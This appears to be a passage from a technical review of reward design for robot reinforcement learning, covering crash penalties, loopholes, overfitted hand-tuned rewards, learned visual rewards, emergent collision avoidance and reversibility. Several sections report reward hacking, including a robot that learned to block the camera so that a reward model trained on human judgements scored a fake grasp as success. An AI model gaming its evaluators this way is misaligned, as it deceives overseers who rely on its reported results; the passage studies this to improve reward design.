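$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues call this $p$ the *indifference point*. At that point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens after half a trip, so

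$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times \text{trip length}$$

In a simple example, a car earns 10 for completing a 1 km trip and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes halfway, it earns 5 for the progress made, minus a penalty $c$. The first equation becomes $0 = 10p + (1-p)(5-c)$, which gives $p/(1-p) = (c-5)/10$ completed trips per crash. Adding the 0.5 km driven before the crash gives $c/10$ kilometres per crash. At that distance the car breaks even, since it earns 10 per kilometre and loses $c$ per crash.

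| Crash penalty $c$ | Driving breaks even with parking at |
|---|---|
| 4 | one crash per 0.4 km, so even a car that crashes halfway on every trip beats a parked one |
| 10 | one crash per 1 km |
| 1,000 | one crash per 100 km |
| 1,000,000 | one crash per 100,000 km |

With a reward of 10 and a crash penalty of 1,000, driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 100 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported collision, then divided by 37 to represent a drunk teenager, because driving above the legal alcohol limit is estimated to multiply the risk by that much. All nine reward functions had indifference points with higher crash rates than the drunk teenager's. Even the most cautious would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came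 from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The learners therefore faced somewhat different trade-offs, though a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

A much larger crash penalty can keep the car from learning to drive, because it crashes constantly at the start of training. If it crashes once per kilometre and the penalty is a million, each kilometre adds 10 to its score and subtracts 1,000,000. Staying parked scores better until the car can drive 100,000 km between crashes, and it can't learn to do that while parked. Standing still is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score, much like the starting pose that Pham and colleagues' arm never left. Even if a skilled car crashes only once per 100,000 trips, nearly every trip returns 10, and the learner gets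 almost no data on the crashes that are supposed to dominate its score.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good policy or gradually raising the penalty's weight. In the worked example, a beginner that crashes every 2 km still gains from driving if $c$ is below 20. Once it drives 50 km between crashes, $c$ can rise to a few hundred, and so on up to the million. The lower weights count as temporary shaping, because the final stage of training uses the true reward. They did not test this proposal. Wang and colleagues' late collision penalty for indoor robots is a one-step version, but its modest gains don't show that the method scales to one crash per 100,000 km.

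They also suggest choosing the final number by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If the 10 in the example were dollars, a fatal crash would need a penalty of $11.6 million, and driving would break even at one fatal crash per 1.16 million km. Other people could then debate the weight instead of relying on one that someone tuned by feel.

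Badly weighted penalties can also cause problems when the car is standing still. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that is stuck behind a stationary obstacle and loses reward for every moment without progress. As in the pillar example, a per-step penalty can make crashing the better option. With a penalty of 0.1 for each tenth of a second and 50 for a collision that ends the episode, the car loses less reward by ramming the obstacle than by waiting more than 50 seconds.

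The most common safety term Abouelazm and colleagues found is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalises a scrape in a car park as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others multiply the penalty by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed. If $v$ is in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is about 22 times the penalty at 2 m/s. Neither method distinguishes a near miss from passing at a safe distance. To do that, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a penalty that grows as the time to a predicted collision shrinks.

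### What the formula leaves out

A reward function doesn't discourage bad behaviour that it doesn't measure. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine driving papers whose rewards have no term for passenger comfort. A car trained only on progress and collisions can brake and swerve violently without being penalised, provided it hits nothing. But adding a comfort term can create a conflict with safety. Two of the papers they reviewed penalise hard braking, even though a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road.

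Sometimes the term is present but measures the wrong thing. Many of the driving rewards use speed or distance travelled as a stand-in for progress, so a car can collect the reward while driving away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is a better measure, but the correct route may lead away from the goal for a while. Even distance along the route has a flaw. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but only the second takes any passengers to their destinations.

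When a policy earns reward by exploiting such a gap, researchers call it a loophole. Several cases involve real machines. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path. Its only actions were forward, left and right, so they expected it to follow the path to the end. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating turns, and it drove up and down the first straight stretch repeatedly. The researchers had to add a reward for moving forward. A hobbyist's log, *Problem and Setup*, describes a small camera-steered robot that first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have continued indefinitely given enough floor space. Its builder called the behaviour correct under the reward as written, and added a penalty that grew until the robot drove straight. This is one person's account of one robot, but it describes the same failure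 as the bicycle, in a physical machine.

Simulated robots often exploit the arithmetic of their rewards. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, trains a small wheeled robot called a Jetbot to drive in a commanded direction. The first reward adds a term for forward speed to a term for facing the right way, so the robot can score on one while neglecting the other. The tutorial then multiplies the terms to make the robot do both. Training goes faster, but when the command points behind the robot, it drives there in reverse, because its forward speed and alignment are both −1 and their product is +1. The tutorial notes that this may be fine, but a robot whose only camera faces forward would risk hitting things it can't see.

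In 2017, DeepMind researchers trained a robot arm to stack bricks, but it flipped a brick over instead of picking it up because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Simulated cars trained together have also found a loophole in a rule about red lights.

Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that loopholes in a reward are hard to rule out. They call a stand-in reward hackable if some change of policy raises its expected return while lowering the return under the true reward. If a designer allows every possible policy, including ones that choose actions at random, then any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable, apart from trivial rewards that score all policies the same. A particular learner may still never find the bad policy, and restricting which policies the learner can express may exclude the bad one.

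Knox and colleagues offer a practical test, which is to edit a recorded drive as little as possible to remove some odd behaviour, then compare the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward favours the odd behaviour. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suspect that this is because the designers had already adjusted the numbers until the obvious loopholes went away.

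### Tuning until it works

That kind of adjustment is nearly universal. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did, changed the weights or terms and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way.

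The designer of a hand-designed reward sees only how it performs with one learning algorithm, one discount factor and one length of training. The reward may overfit to those choices and fail with others.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An artificial creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. The true score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which the creature isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

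They tried 5,196 such functions, training ten learners on each, and ranked the functions by true score. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 functions, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

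One reward function gave −1 per step in every state except fed and not thirsty, where it gave 0.1. Its total true score over training was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99. In the pillar example, a change in the discount factor also sent the robot back to scraping the pillar. Published rewards are therefore hard to reuse without the other training settings, and only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and time step in full.

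Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The true score would have worked as the reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants used a shaped reward instead.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. Booth and colleagues also looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They found that 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward the participant had discarded did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous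 definition, but some of the gaps were huge. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Recordings of participants thinking aloud show that 83 per cent rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, which explains many of the errors. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, the best situation, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, the worst, and 0.3 as partial credit for being hungry but not thirsty. But a learner adds up rewards over time, and the best policy under this reward is never to leave the water. A creature that stays there drinking collects 0.3 on every step, or 60 over the episode. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps away, and the creature has about a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty and having to walk back at −1 per step.

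It is easy to make the same mistake when rewarding a robot for avoiding collisions. If the robot gets a small reward for every step it stays clear of obstacles, it can collect more reward by parking in the middle of an empty room than by driving past obstacles to a goal.

A grid world with four numbers in its reward is much simpler than a humanoid with eighteen reward weights, and nobody has run an experiment of this size on robots, where each training run requires far more resources. The effect may be milder on robots, but Seo and colleagues' complaint about brittle humanoid rewards suggests that it still occurs.

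Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one, since shaping is part of the solution. They also accept changing the reward when watching the robot changes the designer's mind about what the task is. For example, a designer who sees a robot brush past a child's head and realises that clearance matters should change the reward.

### Rewards that machines write or learn

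Reward design can also be automated. Eureka, a system from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as code for simulated robots. It trained a policy with each version, gave the model the results and asked for an improvement. This saves the designer a lot of work, but it is still trial and error, only faster. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually find a reward first and then freeze it while tuning everything else, which makes the overfitting they measured more likely. They recommend tuning both together. Automation can also leave out a necessary term. If the score used to choose among reward functions counts only completed tasks, the chosen function may ignore collisions.

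The potential-based guarantee doesn't apply to generated reward code either. The theorem covers rewards added to a task reward, and Bahrpeyma classifies generated reward code as a replacement for the task reward. A designer who replaces the reward needs a separate proof that the best policy is still the intended one.

More recent work often learns the reward from images instead of writing it in code. A *vision-language model*, a neural network trained on pictures and text, can score how closely a camera image matches an instruction such as "open the drawer". *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using such scores on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. With only a sparse reward for success, the arm succeeded in 37 per cent of trials on average. Adding the raw scores from a model called LIV cut this to 28 per cent. On the door-opening task, success fell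 from 50 per cent to zero.

A raw score rewards the arm on every step it stays in a position that looks right, so hovering near the handle may earn more than pulling it. That would be the same failure as the bicycle riding in circles. The results don't prove it, because a score that was merely noisy could also have spoiled the training. Chowdhury and colleagues reward the change in score from one step to the next, an approach similar to Ng's potentials, and add written feedback from a second model on what went wrong in each attempt. Their full system reached 80 per cent, but an earlier method that also corrected the visual scores reached 76, so the step-to-step changes can't explain all of the improvement.

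Their version also loses the exact guarantee, because it passes each change through a tanh function, which flattens large values, and the sum no longer telescopes. Suppose the score rises in two steps of 1 and then drops by 2 in one step, ignoring discounting and scaling. The rises add $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ and the drop subtracts $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, so the loop gives a net reward of 0.56. An arm that crept towards the goal and jerked back could in principle collect this reward repeatedly. The weight on the shaping shrinks as the arm improves, which limits the effect, and a success rate of 80 per cent suggests that few policies got stuck in such a loop.

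A clearer case of a policy exploiting a learned reward comes from an early system trained on human judgements. In 2017, OpenAI had people compare video clips of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and trained a reward model on their choices. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where it blocked the camera's view and looked like a successful grasp. The reward model favoured this behaviour because people had approved of how the grasp looked on video.

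Designers have responded by checking the scorer before they train with it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tunes the wording of the instruction on a few demonstrations to make the model's judgements of success more accurate, then keeps that wording throughout training. This should catch an ambiguous instruction, but it's less clear that it would catch the hand in front of the camera, because demonstrations show the task done properly and a trained policy may reach states that no demonstrator would visit. *CriticHack* (2026) addresses the harder problem of evaluating visual rewards while a robot policy optimises against them.

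Learned rewards now improve performance on physical robots. *RoboReward* (2026) used a vision-language reward model to train a WidowX, a small robot arm, on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. The success rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent for opening a drawer. Rewards from a human watching the robot still worked better. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports gains on four real tasks across two kinds of robot, but it used the model's progress scores only to weight recorded actions for the policy to imitate. A policy trained this way stays close to the recordings, so it has less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward than one that explores freely.

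These results count completed tasks, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the towel still succeeds if it moves the monkey. Whether it loses reward for the glass depends on what the reward model learned to detect. Nobody can look for a collision term in a neural network as they could in a hand-written reward. This also makes it hard to call any resulting caution emergent in the strict sense, since the network may have been penalising contact all along. Knox and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to judge a learned reward without already knowing the true one, but their parked-car test still works. A designer can use the learned reward to score a video of the arm breaking the glass and a video of the arm not moving, and see which scores higher.

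## How can a robot learn to avoid collisions that its reward never mentions?

A collision can lower a robot's return even when no reward term measures contact, if it makes the robot lose something the reward does count, such as time, energy or forward progress. The five-step stall in the pillar example lowered the return in this way.

### When a detour pays

Suppose the direct path takes $n$ steps, the detour takes $m$ extra steps, and a collision on the direct path delays the robot by $k$ steps. Reaching the goal earns $R$, every step costs $\rho$, and there is no discounting:

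$$G_{\text{detour}} = R-\rho(n+m) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{direct}} = R-\rho(n+k)$$

The detour has the higher return when $k > m$. The step penalty cancels out of this comparison, so penalties of 0.001 and 0.1 favour the same path. The smaller penalty may be harder to learn from, because it shrinks the gap between the two returns, $\rho(k-m)$.

A collision penalty $c$ lowers the direct path's return further, and the condition becomes

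$$k + \frac{c}{\rho} > m$$

A penalty of $c$ has the same effect as $c/\rho$ extra steps of delay. In the pillar example, a penalty of 0.5 equals five steps at 0.1 each, so it gave the same return as the five-step stall. For Hao's arm, which could pass through the pillars, $k$ was zero, and the default penalty made each step inside a pillar equivalent to at most four steps of delay. The actual number was lower because the reward also fell with distance from the goal, so long detours reduced the return further.

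The robot could pass through the pillar after a stall, but after driving into a wall it still has to go round. For a wall, $k$ includes the whole detour plus the wasted steps, so it is always larger than $m$. Driving at a wall that the robot can see is therefore never worthwhile. The collisions that can still be worthwhile are brief scrapes on a tight corner, and gambles.

A gamble arises when the robot can't tell whether it will fit through a gap. If it collides with probability $p$, avoiding the gap pays when

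$$p\left(k+\frac{c}{\rho}\right) > m$$

With $k = 5$, $m = 2$ and no collision penalty, the robot does best by trying any gap where the chance of a collision is below 40 per cent. A penalty worth ten steps lowers that threshold to about 13 per cent. A robot trained only to save time can collide often while following the best policy for its reward.

The size of $k$ depends on simulator settings such as sliding in Habitat. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published navigation systems that follow written directions through simulated homes. With sliding on, 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of successful runs included contact, depending on the system. With sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

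Pham, Luong and Le then added a guard to five of the systems. It cancels a forward step and turns the robot towards open floor if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance or the robot has already stalled at that spot. The guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points with sliding off. With sliding on, success did not change, although more of the successful runs were free of contact. Avoiding collisions therefore helped the robots reach their goals only where collisions held them up. The researchers did not retrain any of the systems, so their figures measure the incentive to avoid collisions, not what a robot would learn from it.

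A reward based on time alone can train physical robots on at least some tasks. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave several kinds of robot a constant negative reward per step until they reached the goal. The robots learned from camera images, without a simulator, in experiments that took nearly 200 hours of robot time. The method worked if the untrained policy reached the goal often enough by chance. Otherwise every path earns the same low reward, so the robot can't learn to favour the one without a collision.

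### An indoor robot with no collision term

Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, give the delay explanation for a much larger system. RING is a policy that finds objects in houses and can run on many different robots. They trained it in AI2-THOR on a million random bodies that differed in size, turning point and camera position. It receives camera images and an instruction, but not the dimensions of its own body. Its reward for each step is

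$$r_t = \max(0,\; d_{\min} - d_t) + s_t - 0.01$$

Here $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the object, $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance so far in the episode, and $s_t$ is 10 when the robot correctly signals that it has found the object. The first term rewards only a new closest approach, so the robot can't earn this reward repeatedly by driving back and forth, as the bicycle did by circling. No term measures contact. Eftekhar and colleagues argue that the policy learns to avoid collisions because a collision wastes a step and leaves the robot more or less where it was.

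They also trained a version with a collision penalty of 0.1 and compared the two on 2,000 random bodies in 2,000 simulated homes.

| Reward | Found the object | Collision rate per step | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision term | 67.62% | 7.77% | 46.90% |
| Collision penalty of 0.1 | 66.33% | 4.03% | 60.57% |

Without the penalty, more than half of the episodes included a collision, so time pressure alone produced fairly weak avoidance. Some robots must have collided repeatedly while others drove cleanly, because at a rate of 7.77 per cent per step, evenly spread collisions would have affected half of all episodes within nine steps, or less than two metres of driving.

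The penalty nearly halved the collision rate. The drop in success is small enough to be due to chance. A measure that combines success with episode length rose slightly, from 56.24 to 56.87, so safer driving apparently took the robots very little extra time.

The formula above, which equates a penalty of 0.1 with ten steps of delay, is exact only without discounting. RING trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so each lost step also lowers the return by postponing the reward of 10 for finding the object. This makes delay much more harmful. For a robot ten steps from the object, one lost step lowers the return by about 0.10, so the penalty is equivalent to one step of delay. It is equivalent to about two and a half steps at a hundred steps from the object, and about seven at two hundred. The postponed progress rewards reduce these numbers a little further.

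By the same calculation, the step penalty accounts for only about a tenth of the return the robot loses with each wasted step. The rest comes from discounting the success reward, so removing the 0.01 penalty would leave most of the incentive to avoid collisions.

Eftekhar and colleagues also gave the policy the dimensions of its body and the placement of its cameras. This did not help. The collision rate was 8.0 per cent, and 46.54 per cent of episodes were free of collisions. They suggest that the camera images already provide most of this information, or that many collisions involve objects the robot never sees. It may also be that RING, like Hao's arms, would have used the extra information only if the reward had encouraged it more strongly to avoid collisions. The published comparison doesn't include a version with both the body description and the penalty.

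### The experts that RING copied

RING learned to avoid obstacles partly from expert planners. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate a million paths from these planners, which were designed to keep away from obstacles.

Each planner had a full map of the house and knew the size of the robot's body. It marked every position where the body would fit and gave each one a penalty of $1/d^3$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to a cap. It then found the path to the object with the lowest total penalty. Halving the distance to an obstacle multiplies the penalty by eight, so the paths run down the middle of rooms and corridors. (The paper's main text gives the penalty as $1/d$, and its appendix gives the cube.) This hand-written penalty is much like Hao's field, but it shaped the demonstrations instead of the reward. RING's avoidance passes the strict test for emergence,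 although its designers had already specified clearance in the planners.

No published version of RING skips the imitation stage, so the nearest comparison is with two other policies that Eftekhar and colleagues tested on the same simulated robots. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of reward as RING but trains by reinforcement learning alone. *FLaRe* (2024) starts with a policy that imitated shortest-path planners, then improves it with reinforcement learning on a sparse reward. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision for the tall, wheeled Stretch, the smaller LoCoBot and the four-legged Unitree A1.

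| Policy | Training | Stretch | LoCoBot | Unitree A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoliFormer | Reinforcement learning alone, on the robot tested | 45.0 | 42.0 | 49.25 |
| FLaRe | Imitation of shortest paths, then reinforcement learning | 62.0 | – | – |
| RING | Imitation of paths with clearance, then reinforcement learning, on random bodies | 67.0 | 64.5 | 48.5 |

On the Stretch, the share of episodes without a collision was 17 to 22 percentage points higher for the two policies that began with imitation, FLaRe and RING, than for PoliFormer. This suggests that imitation accounts for a good part of RING's collision avoidance. Having demonstrations at all may matter more than the penalty RING's planners applied for passing close to obstacles, because FLaRe's demonstrations came from shortest-path planners and it still did nearly as well as RING. On the A1, however, PoliFormer and RING did about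 equally well. The policies also differ in other ways, such as training time and the number of robot bodies they trained on, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of imitation.

PoliFormer is the better evidence that robots learn to avoid collisions because collisions delay them, but its robots still hit something in more than half of their episodes. It is hard to say how much avoidance that rate reflects without comparing it with the rate for a similar policy trained where collisions waste no time.

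When RING controlled a tall robot with a low camera, the robot tried to drive under a bed, hit it, and then went round. The expert planners always had information about whether a body would fit, so their paths contain no failed attempts. RING learned to recover from a collision during reinforcement learning instead. The robot's first attempt looks like the gamble described above.

### Energy in place of a list of penalties

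For any quantity that the reward counts, contact lowers the return if it uses up more of that quantity than a detour would. In walking robots, an energy penalty can discourage many unwanted movements at once, because a dragging foot wastes work against friction and a twitching leg wastes it every time it speeds up.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the Unitree A1 with this reward:

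$$r = 20v^{*} - 20\,|v_x - v^{*}| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}\cdot\dot{\boldsymbol{q}}$$

Here $v^{*}$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, and $\omega$ is the turning rate. The last term is the mechanical power of the twelve motors, calculated from their torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ and speeds $\dot{\boldsymbol{q}}$. The first term is a survival bonus that cancels the speed penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot gets zero and one that walks at the target speed gets $20v^{*}$ minus the energy cost. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and then began to move.

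This reward does not specify the order in which the feet touch the ground. At a target speed of 0.375 m/s, the robot learned to walk, lifting one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonal legs moving together, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The physical robot used the same gaits. Fu and colleagues also tracked several penalties that designers often add by hand, including those for torque, joint speed and foot slip. All of them fell during training, although none were in the reward. Zhong and colleagues' table for the Go2 has a separate weight for each of those three penalties.

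The upright posture was not emergent, because an episode ended if the body dropped below 28 cm, rolled more than about 23 degrees or pitched more than about 11. The policy could also command joint positions only within a limited range of the standing pose.

The energy term was necessary, because without it the robot made rapid tapping movements that could burn out its motors. But it was a small part of the reward. If the published energy figures are in joules, it took about 1.6 per step from the trotting robot's possible 18. The speed term got the robot moving, and the energy term favoured efficient ways of moving. Even with both terms, the robot did not always learn the most efficient gait. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds from scratch, it only walked and trotted, and it kept trotting at high speeds where bouncing uses less energy. They had to train it first to imitate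 the three separate policies.

*LoComposition* (2026) reports a similar result on rough ground. With no reward terms for gait, a four-legged robot learned to bound, moving its front legs together and then its hind legs. Adding a penalty for energy use made it trot and cut the energy it needed to travel a given distance by 76 per cent.

Other criteria produce other gaits. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) trained separate policies to choose gaits under different criteria, and found that bounding was good for keeping contact forces low but not for matching a commanded speed. *AllGaits* (2024) discusses why most learned robots trot at every speed, and notes that their rewards usually contain many terms for stability as well. Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, argue that avoiding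 falls matters alongside saving energy. Their robot switched from trotting to springing off all four feet when it had to cross a series of gaps. Fu and colleagues also discouraged falls, through the survival bonus and the termination rules, so their gaits don't come from saving energy alone.

A designer who uses an energy penalty therefore still chooses the kind of gait, though less directly than with a reward term for each foot. The designer must also tune the penalty's weight. *ECO* (2026) argues that such weights have no clear physical meaning and that energy penalties are often too weak to reduce torque much. In *LoComposition*, the weight sets the trade-off between efficiency and the ability to cross rough terrain.

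### Harder ground and more varied starts

Fu and colleagues also needed uneven ground. On a flat floor, all ten training runs with the same reward ended in tilted, unstable gaits. A robot loses no reward when its feet skim a flat floor, so training does not favour lifting them higher. On bumpy ground, a low foot catches and the robot slows down or falls. The bumps create the delay $k$ that is absent on a flat floor, and they replaced the reward for foot clearance that other designers had used.

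Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, had relied on the same idea for whole obstacle courses. They trained simulated bodies to move forward along tracks with hurdles, gaps, overhead platforms and walls, and generated a new track for every episode. Their four-legged body had one of the shortest rewards in this literature:

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

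The robot earns reward for forward speed $v_x$ and for keeping its torso upright ($n_z$), and loses some for motor effort $u$. It learned to jump gaps and to turn left and right around walls. A wall across the track stops forward motion, so a robot that stays behind it earns almost nothing.

The humanoid learned to get round walls even though one of its reward terms discouraged it. It lost $0.05y^2$ per step at a distance $y$ from the middle of the track, or 0.2 at two metres. At a forward speed of 1 m/s it gained about 1 per step, so the way round still paid. (The paper's main text says the four-legged body had such a term too, but the published formula has none.)

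A robot can learn to get past a wall without learning to avoid touching it. Neither reward penalises a shoulder that brushes the wall without slowing the body, and Heess and colleagues evaluated their policies by return and by how the movement looked, not by counting contacts. Besides the reward, the designers gave both bodies a height map of the ground ahead and to the sides, and they ended an episode when the humanoid's head dropped too low. The humanoid's results varied widely between training runs and were sensitive to that termination rule.

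The robot must also be able to get past the obstacles by luck at first. A simpler two-legged walker learned faster on tracks where the hurdles grew taller along the way than on tracks that mixed high and low hurdles from the start. Training on hurdles also tended to help the walker and the four-legged body cope with slippery or sloping ground. Heess and colleagues do not claim that varied terrain is enough to produce good behaviour.

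*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting states instead of the terrain. A robot arm was trained on tasks such as inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into a cabinet. Some episodes started with the gripper far from the object, and others with the gripper touching the object, holding it in the air, or holding it almost in place. The arm first learned to finish the task from nearly complete states, then from earlier and earlier ones, without any demonstrations. Narrowing the range of starting grasps slowed learning and lowered success.

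Every task used the same reward, with the same weights. It gives 1 for success, up to 0.1 each for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to the goal, and small penalties for large or jerky motions. It also subtracts 100 when the robot enters an abnormal state, which ends the episode. This penalty equals the success reward for a hundred steps, so the designers did not leave this part of safety to emerge.

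The strategies that emerged rely heavily on contact. The arm flips the drawer over and pushes it in without grasping it firmly, and it presses the table leg against the tabletop to get a better grip. Touching the table saves time here, so the condition that led other robots to avoid contact encourages it instead. On the physical arm, policies that used only camera images succeeded in 85 per cent of trials with the peg, 56 per cent with the leg and 15 per cent with the drawer. For the peg, only 22 per cent succeeded on the first try, and the rest involved dropping it and trying again.

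One part of the arm, the camera on its wrist, shouldn't touch anything. Yin and colleagues protected it without a penalty by surrounding the camera mount in the simulator with an invisible solid shell larger than the real part. The simulated arm collides and gets stuck sooner than the real one would, so a policy that learns to avoid getting stuck keeps the real camera clear of the table by the thickness of the shell. Hao needed a reward term to produce a margin like that.

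## Can a general principle such as reversibility produce safe behaviour?

A robot that loses time in every collision has a reason to avoid obstacles, but only while its task rewards speed. Some researchers have looked for a principle that would keep a robot safe whatever its task, without mentioning obstacles. One candidate is to avoid any action the robot can't undo.

In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) tested this principle on a small wheeled robot. They suspected that the most harmful actions in the real world tend to be irreversible. A robot that falls down the stairs can't climb back up, and one that pushes a door shut may not be able to open it. A single rule against irreversible actions could then replace separate rules against falling, colliding and shutting doors.

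### How pushing an object makes a reversal fail

A *reversibility* pairs an action with a second action that should undo it:

$$\big((s,a),\ (s',\bar a)\big)$$

Action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the reverse action $\bar a$ should take it from $s'$ back to $s$. Real robots rarely return to exactly $s$, so the reversal counts as successful if the final state is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. A *reversibility model* is the set of action pairs $(a, \bar a)$ that the robot expects to work.

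The states here are sensor readings. If a robot's only sensors are counters that record how far each wheel has turned, every move counts as reversible, because driving back by the same amount returns the counters to their old values, even if the robot has pushed a vase across the room. Kruusmaa and colleagues gave their robot this simple model and then added proximity sensors, which detect nearby objects. The robot then tested which of its old reversals still worked when the new readings were included.

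The table shows successive states of a robot with one front sensor. Each state consists of the left wheel counter, the right wheel counter and the distance to the object ahead, in comparable units.

| Situation | Start | After driving forward 10 | After driving back 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 15 away, no contact | (0, 0, 15) | (10, 10, 5) | (0, 0, 15) |
| Object 8 away, robot pushes it | (0, 0, 8) | (10, 10, 0) | (0, 0, 10) |

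In the second row, the robot reaches the object after 8 units and pushes it for another 2. When it backs up, its wheel counters return to zero, but the object is now 10 units away instead of 8, so the reversal fails. The readings are the same if the object is a wall and the wheels slip for the last 2 units, or if the motors stall and the software records the move as complete. The robot can therefore learn that driving forward is irreversible when something is close ahead, even though its program does not refer to collisions or identify which sensor faces forward.

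However, the principle provides no safety margin. Stopping 1 unit from a wall is as reversible as stopping 50 units away, so reversibility gives the robot no more incentive to keep its distance than a contact penalty alone gave Hao's arm. A light touch that moves nothing also counts as reversible.

Whether a push counts as reversible also depends on which actions the robot's model includes. Kruusmaa and colleagues point out that the robot could drive round behind the object and push it back 2 units, or drag it back with a gripper. If the model included those longer sequences, pushing would be reversible. Their robot learned that pushing is bad because they discarded failed reversals instead of searching for another way back.

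### The Khepera experiment

The robot was a Khepera II, a cylinder about 7 cm across with two driven wheels and a ring of eight proximity sensors. Kruusmaa and colleagues set its motors to stall before the wheels slipped, which let them detect collisions. The robot could take short and long steps forwards and backwards in one set of runs, and could also turn clockwise and anticlockwise in another. They ran both sets in a rectangular arena and in a triangular one only slightly larger than the robot.

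The robot repeated a cycle of an action, its supposed reverse and a random action, while two learners received the same data. After each reversal, the reversibility learner recorded how far the readings were from their starting values. To predict the result of an action, it found the most similar state in which the robot had tried that action. If the reversal had failed there, it predicted a collision.

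The comparison learner used reinforcement learning with an explicit collision penalty. It received −5 for a collision and otherwise a reward proportional to the distance travelled, 2 for a short step and 6 for a long one. It predicted a collision when its learned value for an action was negative.

With straight-line moves, both learners reached about 80 per cent correct predictions within 200 to 300 steps. With turns, both took around 1,900 to 2,100 steps to settle. They were roughly equally fast in the rectangular arena, and the comparison learner was slightly faster in the triangular one. The reversibility learner received feedback less often, since it could test a reversal only once every three steps, while the comparison learner got a reward at every step.

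The experiment scored the two learners on how many collisions they correctly predicted. It did not test whether they could avoid collisions, because the robot followed a script throughout and neither learner controlled it. Kruusmaa and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as obstacle avoidance emerging from an abstract principle. They do report that a robot avoided obstacles in an earlier experiment when they suppressed its irreversible actions.

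The comparison learner was also a weak baseline. Its discount factor was zero, so it used only the immediate reward. A long step without a collision earned 6, so the learner's value for long steps became negative only if more than about 55 per cent of them ended in a collision. For short steps the threshold was about 29 per cent. A learner that estimated the chance of a collision directly might have predicted better than either.

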